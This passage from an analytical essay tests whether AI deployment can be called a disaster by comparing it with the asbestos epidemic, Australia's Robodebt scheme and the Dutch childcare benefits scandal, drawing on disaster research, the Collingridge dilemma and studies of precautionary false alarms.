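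The critic also has to say which system the losses came from. AI in a hospital and AI in a car have different operators, regulators and ways of failing, and Kroll and colleagues admit that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is often hard to fix. The critic can still draw it widely, as Ralph Nader did with cars in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the book from which Kroll and colleagues took their title. Nader attributed crashes to how manufacturers designed cars, while the industry treated them as isolated incidents caused by careless drivers. His wide boundary was useful because many of the injuries had a common cause, the "second collision" of the passenger with the inside of the car, which seat belts could prevent. A critic of AI deployment needs a similar common cause. Release without adequate testing is probably the best candidate, but it would have to explain harms as different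 as a hospital's mistaken list of priorities and a car's failure to recognise a person in the road.

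## Asbestos, a disaster from ordinary use

Asbestos products caused harm while working as intended, unlike the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island or the seal that failed on Challenger. They kept heat in boilers and held back fires, but the dust killed people who breathed it while mining asbestos, spinning it, fitting it or living near the factory. Critics who call AI deployment itself a disaster mostly mean harm from normal use, so asbestos is the closest past match to their claim.

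### From the first warning to the bans

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into strong, heat-resistant fibres. Mining of the most common type, chrysotile or "white" asbestos, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Nobody acted on her report, although it was never refuted.

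A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in the room where he had started. No one checked whether the other nine had died. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile mills. Britain's Factory Department decided in 1917 that there was too little evidence to act, but by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

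The first proper health study, by the British inspectors Merewether and Price, appeared in 1930. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, affected 66 percent of workers with at least 20 years in the industry and none of those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

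Doctors began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany allowed workers to claim compensation for it from 1943. In 1953, the British asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. He found that workers exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

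In 1960, Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos and had only played on waste dumps as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

European imports nevertheless did not peak until the mid-1970s. Britain tightened its rules in 1969, but the new dust limit took no account of cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later argued that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that level. France banned all asbestos in 1997. Britain decided on a ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the European Union followed. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost, partly because nobody could show that "controlled use"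 of asbestos protected workers. Some specialists had long thought it could. Murray (1990), a later Murray than the doctor of 1906, argued in the history *Asbestos* that the material still had uses valuable to society if it was properly controlled.

Canada eventually promised its own full ban, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Asbestos*. The World Health Organization's *Asbestos* (2024) reports that more than 50 member states prohibit the material, which is well under half of the total.

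### A delay of forty years

Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40 years on average. A ban therefore lowers the death rate very little in its first decades. *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous* (Slavin, 2006) gives an estimate of about 90,000 British mesothelioma deaths between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001, when the British ban was already in force.

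The WHO estimates that asbestos exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide, accounting for over 70 percent of all deaths from work-related cancers. The figure uses estimates for 2016 and leaves out people exposed elsewhere. *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2021), from the Australian government's Asbestos Safety and Eradication Agency, gives a more exact figure of 219,000 and puts deaths from asbestos-related disease in Australia at about 4,000 a year. Official estimates used to be much lower. *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025), from the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, notes that the International Labour Organization was still giving a figure of 100,000 in 2006. However much of the increase is real, it is hard to imagine the official toll of an earthquake doubling long after the event.

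The delay also helped the industry defend itself. Dust levels in factories fell over the decades, so whenever researchers showed that exposure had harmed people, managers could reply that conditions were much better now. Showing that the new conditions were also harmful meant waiting another 20 to 40 years for workers who had started under them to fall ill, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and they find it in Montague Murray's evidence of 1906 and in a 1964 conference paper suggesting that the Rochdale factory might have eliminated the danger.

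Workers made the simpler mistake of judging the danger by the colleagues who stayed healthy. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to former colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The colleagues who could have shown the danger were dead or too ill to come. Deane had explained this error in 1898, writing that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive in it.

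### Why no single event marked the disaster

Asbestos killed people one at a time, often long after they had left the job, so its history has no single day comparable to the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979 or the loss of Challenger on 28 January 1986. Tuberculosis, pneumonia and heart failure complicated the diagnosis in the early cases, and smoking did so later. When Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale asbestos worker, died in 1924, her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. In one industrial town, that many deaths could seem normal for a dusty trade.

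Researchers also spent too long studying the factories, where the rules applied and dust levels were falling. Insulation workers and others who used asbestos were breathing more of it than factory workers were, and Peto called neglecting them a "stupid mistake". The CDC, the American public health agency, lists pipe fitters, plumbers and sheet metal workers among those with documented disease, and a study of asbestos factories would not have included any of them.

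A television documentary eventually prompted some of the response that an accident might have. In 1982 a British channel broadcast a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, who had worked for a few months at a Yorkshire asbestos plant and developed mesothelioma at 47. The government responded by adopting recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, although his own, more careful work had not produced nearly as quick a response.

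Asbestos is an awkward case under the four tests. It passes the cause test easily for mesothelioma, which is very rare without it, and less easily for lung cancer, which smoking also causes. A study of asbestos workers found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. Asbestos also passes the boundary test, because import figures and death records can mark the extent of the disaster much as rainfall records mark the extent of a drought.

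The other two tests depend on which community is meant. IOSH, a professional body for workplace safety specialists, puts British deaths from past exposure at around 5,000 a year. Despite this toll, the country's schools and hospitals kept working, so it is hard to say that Britain as a whole suffered a disaster in the UN's sense. However, when the American doctor Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers in the United States with at least 20 years of exposure, he found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 339. The OECD's draft allows an occupation to count as a community, and this one clearly suffered serious disruption, since almost nine out of ten of its long-serving members had the disease.

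### Names for slow disasters

Several scholars have tried to describe disasters that go on for years without a central event. The American sociologist Kai Erikson argued in *A New Species of Trouble* (1995) that disasters people cause are particularly disruptive to communities. He was most interested in toxic ones, which he said "contaminate rather than merely damage". The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble*, an essay that applies his ideas to fires in Los Angeles, explains that a plane crash is a technological disaster but not a toxic one. After a chemical spill, people can't tell where the poison is, so they fear it everywhere, including in their own bodies. Such a disaster has no clear end for someone who may have inhaled something years ago, whereas a flood is over when the water goes down.

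One British surgeon breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital, where he worked as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and his family won £1.15 million in compensation in 2000. Anyone else who used the tunnels in those years had good reason to feel the dread that Erikson describes. But for most of the century asbestos workers knew little about the danger, so they felt little dread. Erikson's account therefore fits communities that have discovered their contamination better than those that don't yet know about it.

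Neighbours often help one another after a flood or a tornado, but after technological disasters people commonly fall out over who was responsible, who has really suffered and whom they can trust. The sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive community" for this pattern. Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community*, tested part of the idea with data from Alaska three and a half years after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Being party to a lawsuit, and the stress of the lawsuit, were prominent sources of psychological distress and of the belief that the spill had damaged the community. They concluded that litigation prevents a timely recovery, and suggested alternatives.

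Litigants may also have been the people with the most to lose from the spill, so one cannot blame the courts for all of their distress. The damage from the spill also lasted. More than 20 years later, the official trustees classed only 10 of 26 affected resources and species as recovered, according to Contexts' *The BP Disaster as an Exxon Valdez Rerun*.

The asbestos cases partly justify lawsuits, which can prolong a community's suffering but can also be the only way it finds out what happened. Turner Brothers paid some widows £1 a week, under arrangements that had hardly changed since the 1930s, until campaigners and the courts forced it to improve them. In 1994 it set aside up to £1 billion for claims. Gee and Greenberg add that trials often expose the difference between what a company said about a hazard and what it did.

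In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon used "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, so that most people do not regard it as violence. Its victims are disproportionately poor, and it is less suited to television than an explosion. Asbestos fits this description, since its use shifted largely to developing countries as richer ones gave it up. The historian Scott Gabriel Knowles uses "slow disaster" for a long process in which the event that people usually call the disaster is only one moment. When a levee breaks, for example, he would include the years of neglected maintenance before it and the years of unequal recovery afterwards.

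Nixon and Knowles correct a real bias towards spectacular events, but their terms make it harder to classify AI. If a disaster can begin generations before anyone notices and continue indefinitely, almost any lasting injustice might qualify, and the boundary test no longer excludes much.

The definition of a creeping crisis is a little stricter. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) defines it as a threat to widely shared values or "life-sustaining systems" that evolves over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow it, political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities deal with it only partially or inadequately. Asbestos fits every part of this definition. Kershaw's death foreshadowed many others, attention rose with each television programme, and the 1931 rules were a partial response that nobody enforced.

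However, Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis as a threat, which may keep growing or subside, so it is closer to a hazard than to a disaster. Their definition also requires an inadequate official response, which is hard to judge before knowing how large the threat is. Someone in 1917 who thought asbestos dust was a minor irritant would have considered the response sufficient.

### Acting before the effects are known

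David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less damage.

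Dependence made asbestos hard to remove, but ignorance explains less of the delay than the dilemma implies. Regulators knew by 1930 that most long-serving workers had asbestosis. They did not know about mesothelioma, but strict dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many cases of mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg put much of the blame on money. The price of asbestos did not include the costs of illness and removal, which fell on workers, their families, health services, insurers and building owners. Substitutes existed, such as the mineral wool that insulated many American oil refineries in the 1940s and 1950s, but industry cartels worked to slow their spread.

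The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, whereas the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the government expected between 1969 and 2030. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993.

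People who collect missed warnings naturally choose warnings that turned out to be right. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume consisted of such cases. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government acted against a danger that did not exist, but received none that they thought suitable. The agency acknowledged this gap in its second volume, published in 2013, which includes a review by Hansen and Tickner. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

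They gathered 88 cases that other writers had presented as false alarms. To count as a real one, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was absent. Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than it feared.
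- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems irrelevant in humans.
- For years American regulators were reluctant to let companies sterilise food with radiation, despite evidence that it was safe for consumers.

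Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced". Their four-in-88 result is real, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 88 cases came mainly from a few books and articles by people complaining about overreaction, so they don't represent all precautionary decisions, and the ratio doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong. It also leaves out warnings that everybody forgot.

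The proportion of false alarms also depends on how one counts the undecided cases. Their full list includes 28 real risks, four false alarms and 32 cases that are still open. False alarms therefore make up one in eight of the decided cases. If all the open cases turned out to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the proportion would rise to more than half. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two. Some cases may also stay open forever because a government has banned the product, so nobody is using it and there is nothing new to study.

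That definition of a false positive excludes alarms that caused harm but did not lead to regulation. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led many British parents to refuse it, even though large studies found no link with autism. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the scare counts as an "unregulated alarm" rather than a false positive.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the original study's attempt to count but raised a more basic objection, that it classified many highly uncertain risks as "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria could count a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that others might get different numbers.

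Two of the four cases suggest that an overreaction can cause harm or take years to correct. Hansen and Tickner think that governments can correct overreactions quickly, and the 1976 swine flu programme did stop within months. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The evidence suggested that the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. Governments were slow to correct their mistake with irradiated food. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow new uses until the 1980s.

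### Asbestos in the walls of society

The science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow compares AI with asbestos in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), published on his website Craphound. "AI is the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society", he writes, and he expects later generations to spend a long time digging it out. His argument is mostly that salesmen can persuade employers to replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs. He expects the owners of the expensive models to shut them down when investors stop paying for them. By then, he argues, no one will be left to do the work, because the people who used to do it will have retired, retrained or given up.

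Every step of Doctorow's argument is open to dispute. AI may do some jobs well, companies may keep useful models running after a crash, and models that anyone can already download would remain available if their makers failed. Even if he is right about all of it, asbestos is dangerous while it remains in place or when someone disturbs it, and safe removal ends the danger, whereas the harm he describes starts when the AI disappears. He is describing a vulnerability, and an office could avoid most of the trouble by keeping a few of its old staff.

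His comparison works better for software. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), from his newsletter Pluralistic, he argues that executives value AI for producing enormous amounts of code, but somebody will have to maintain every line. This resembles asbestos in buildings quite closely. Asbestos remains in some 1.5 million British buildings, according to IOSH, and the people now most at risk include builders and maintenance workers who cut into it decades after it was installed. Badly understood code can also sit harmlessly until a programmer has to change it. But unlike asbestosis, which is irreversible, bad code can be fixed, although finding and rewriting it is tedious and expensive.

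*The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast interview with Doctorow about his book of the same name, summarises his view that the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work matter more than what the technology can do. His view is similar to the claim about unrestricted deployment, which also concerns arrangements, but it applies less well to asbestos, because the fibres cause disease in a factory whoever owns it.

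Researchers can measure asbestos in fibres per cubic metre and compare people who breathed more with people who breathed less. They could also study mesothelioma, a cancer that is rarely caused by anything else. AI has no common unit of exposure, and the harms people attribute to it, such as a wrongful arrest or a lost job, also have other causes, just as lung cancer can be caused by smoking. The British government took about 30 years after Doll's paper to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Proving that AI caused a harm will probably be at least as difficult. That difficulty would not show that AI is harmless, since asbestos was causing lung cancer throughout the years when workers went uncompensated.

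AI's effects also depend heavily on how people use it. The same system might mislead one student and teach another, and an institution can change the result by checking the output or allowing appeals. Many AI harms are easier to undo than a cancer. Developers often see a failure soon after release and can withdraw or alter the model in days. This is the kind of reversibility Collingridge favored, as long as customers can still manage without the model.

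The exceptions are effects that build up slowly, such as effects on what children learn or on skills that people stop practising. The delay before harm can be measured could be a worse problem for these than it was for asbestos. Dust levels changed over decades, but developers replace AI models within months, so by the time anyone measures a long-term effect, the developer can truthfully say that the study concerned an old model.

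The benefits of AI may be much larger than those of asbestos, but people once thought highly of asbestos too. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) observes that the problem would never have grown so bad if the material had not seemed so remarkably good. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Gee and Greenberg reply that the journal badly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. The Lancet had in effect compared asbestos with no insulation, when it should have compared it with mineral wool. Similarly, unrestricted AI deployment should be compared with deploying the same technology with more testing and more limits on its use, rather than with having no AI. The relevant benefits are those that would be lost under the limits.

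The weak regulations of 1931 covered parts of asbestos manufacturing, but much of the worst exposure happened among people who installed the products. Rules that apply only to the companies that build AI models could leave a similar gap if most of the harm occurs in the offices, schools and clinics that use the models.

Deane had suggested in 1898 that reliable statistics comparing workers' health and deaths would settle the matter for less obvious harms, but she added that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. AI researchers can collect data far more easily, but they need an unexposed group for comparison. Unrestricted deployment tends to remove that group because almost everyone starts using the technology at about the same time. A staged release, with some regions or institutions starting later than others, would preserve one for a while.

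## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s, Australia wrongly demanded money from people on welfare benefits, and the Netherlands did the same to parents who received help with childcare costs. Both governments used automated systems, and official inquiries later investigated the harm. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used a simple rule rather than machine learning, while the Dutch system included a model that learned from past cases. A government can count the people harmed by such demands much sooner than the decades researchers needed to count those harmed by asbestos, because its records list the demands.

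### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her earnings for the year are A$13,000. Robodebt's software divided annual earnings evenly across the year, so it would have treated her as earning A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

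The software then compared the A$500 with the zero she had reported and treated the difference as undeclared earnings. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 (an invented rate, but the real rules worked similarly), she would seem to have received A$200 too much on 13 occasions. She would get a bill for A$2,600 plus a 10 percent penalty, although she owed nothing.

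The method is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight and whose employer tells the tax office exactly when the job began and ended. But employers could report the whole financial year as the period worked, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

Australia already compared tax records with benefit records before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to be a reason to look into a case. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. From September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, sent out 20,000 notices a week and treated the mismatch itself as the evidence.

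Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

Many people never responded, often because the letter went to an old address. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, and the department averaged the income of those who didn't. Others logged on and confirmed their yearly income total, which was correct, without any warning that their answer would lead to a debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

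According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and it recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

### Legal advice that officials set aside

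In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But when officials wrote the proposal for Cabinet a few weeks later, they left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point. Instead, Social Services obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", and gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied.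 He reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics from then on.

Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, were cancelling individual debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA only partly matches this case, because NASA's engineers reviewed each warning openly, while some of these officials hid the warnings they received.

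Two Federal Court cases ended the scheme. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government therefore settled the second case, Amato, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

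### What the inquiries found, and the compensation

Victims started a class action on the day of that announcement. The Federal Court of Australia judge who approved its first settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up", even a huge one, is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy.

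The Royal Commission of 2022 and 2023 made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

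The Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues at Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

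The government had promised in 2020 to refund everything it had recovered through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts. It paid a further A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. Documents from the Royal Commission led two victims to challenge that settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach explains that most people who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything more. Those who suffered worse harm can apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim if a debt contributed to a death that made them ill.

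About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026, roughly a quarter of the people the government had wrongly billed. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between that month and March 2027, and individual payments to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

Robodebt also lost money. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which Robodebt was the largest item. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, then the minister for government services, quoted the Royal Commission's estimate of a net cost of about A$565 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after the new settlement.

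### The Dutch rule and the Dutch model

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and checks the claims afterwards. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch allowances fraudulently, and politicians demanded stricter checks.

From that year the tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Developers trained the model on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores without being given an explanation of the score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using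 nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

A check could ruin a family because the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance over a small shortfall. If a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parents paid only €900 of their €1,000 share, the authority demanded the full €9,000 back, though they were only €100 short. A missing signature or receipt could have the same result. Where officials alleged intent or gross negligence, they also refused to let the parents pay in instalments.

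The authority identified many of the families through their childminding agencies rather than through the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated whole agencies at once and stopped their customers' allowances because it suspected the agencies of cheating.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could ask for a proportionate amount. By then two members of parliament and a few journalists had been pursuing the matter for some time. In its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented injustice", a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned on 15 January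 2021.

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the state has recognised over 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government's online announcement (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026). Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000 plus the money the authority wrongly took. By February 2026 every recognised parent had received a full assessment, though about 7,400 had objected to theirs.

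Parents who lost more than this, such as a home or a job, can claim additional damages, but progress has been slow. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (March 2026) reports about 19,000 applications and 3,300 completed payments. Some 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. Most prefer a foundation that hears each parent's story in person. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that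 the government sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and time limits of the process.

### Whether to blame the software or the policy

Many accounts of Robodebt treat the software as central, as the title of AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) does. The Royal Commission gave this view some support when it concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The scheme's scale also supports it. Human Services planned to pursue about 867,000 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken over 40 years at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year. An officer who phoned the employer of the woman in the example would also have learned that she had lost her job.

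The other view is that the software only carried out a bad policy. Shah, who wrote *Australia's Robodebt scheme* as a public policy student at Oxford, blames a political culture that made scapegoats of people on welfare. Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and officials were under pressure to find savings. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff manually raised debts from tax data in much the same way. When the online system failed, the department brought in many temporary workers and continued the scheme.

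Neither the rule nor the software would have done as much harm without the other. If officers had applied the averaging rule by hand at their old pace, they would have wronged far fewer people and would probably have noticed some of the errors. If the software had followed the law, the department would have sent many unwelcome letters but raised few false debts. The policy still seems the more basic cause, because officials adopted averaging, and kept using it, after lawyers had warned them against it. The software added speed, but it did a division that any office computer of the 1980s could have done, so Robodebt is evidence about automation in government and only indirectly about AI.

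The Dutch case does involve a learning model, but it mainly affected which parents suffered, and the severity of the harm depended on the law. Without the model, officials would have picked other parents to check and ruined some of them in the same way. If the model had been used with a proportionate rule, the family that was €100 short would have repaid a modest sum. Singling out foreigners would still have been a serious wrong, but it would not have cost tens of thousands of people their savings. AI deployment therefore fails the cause test as the main source of the Dutch harm, although it helps explain why the harm fell so heavily on immigrant families.

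A critic of unrestricted deployment also has to show that more limits would have prevented the damage. Australia already had the most important limit, because the Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, but officials evaded it. They might also have evaded a second law against averaging income.

Rules about testing and openness look more promising. Human Services launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots, in which most people had failed to respond, and put off testing the screens with users until the following year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. If the department had published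 its averaging rule in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic. The lack of such rules therefore probably prolonged the harm, even if it did not start it.

### Whether harm to a minority can be a disaster for society

In the statement *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australian attorney-general Rowland called the policies behind Robodebt "disastrous". They were disastrous in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether they meet disaster researchers' definitions depends on who counts as the community.

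The boundary test is fairly easy to apply. Robodebt had a start and an end, and the government can state to the dollar how much it took from each person. It is less clear who was harmed, because debts also affect people who never received a bill. The new Australian settlement covers some bereaved relatives. In the Netherlands, a court in The Hague ruled on 25 November 2026 that the state was liable for the harm one victim's children had suffered. Three members of parliament sent the government written questions about the ruling the following week (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

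The same family's case illustrates the capacity test. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the Dutch opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports from the judgment that the authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from the mother, some of it correctly. Officials also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare allowances. In 2017 they began taking part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She told the court that she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute this. The court treated the case as exceptional, so other families did not necessarily fare as badly.

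After a flood, people who can't cope turn to the state for help, but in these scandals the state caused the trouble and took the benefits that exist to help people through a bad year. Few of the Australians affected had relatives or savings that could absorb a sudden debt of several thousand dollars. Many told the court they were ashamed of being branded "welfare cheats", the kind of blame that can divide communities after technological disasters. At the household level, both scandals clearly meet the disruption and capacity tests.

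Neither scandal was a disaster at the level of the whole country. The 433,000 Australians affected by Robodebt were less than 2 percent of the population, and the Dutch parents recognised as victims were a much smaller share of theirs. Schools, hospitals and shops in both countries worked as usual. Even the fall of the Dutch government changed little in daily life, because the ministers stayed on as caretakers and an election was already due in March 2021.

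The Dutch office responsible for redress did eventually lower its standards under pressure, as Quarantelli's hospitals do in a disaster. The state found that it could not assess every family's losses individually, so it paid a flat minimum to everyone it recognised and steered thousands of others towards standard amounts. The strain fell on that office rather than on the country as a whole.

A critic can reasonably appeal to the "community" in the UN and OECD definitions, which falls between the household and the country, since the OECD's draft lets a shared characteristic define one. But the group must have been identifiable before the harm. If the shared characteristic could be having received a false debt, every injustice with enough victims would be a disaster, since its victims are by definition all harmed. The insulation workers whom Selikoff examined qualify, because they were an occupation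 long before most of them had asbestosis. Australians on benefits were also a recognisable group, but many of them never received a Robodebt. The best candidates are probably the customers of a Dutch childminding agency that the anti-fraud team investigated, who often knew one another and lost their allowances at about the same time.

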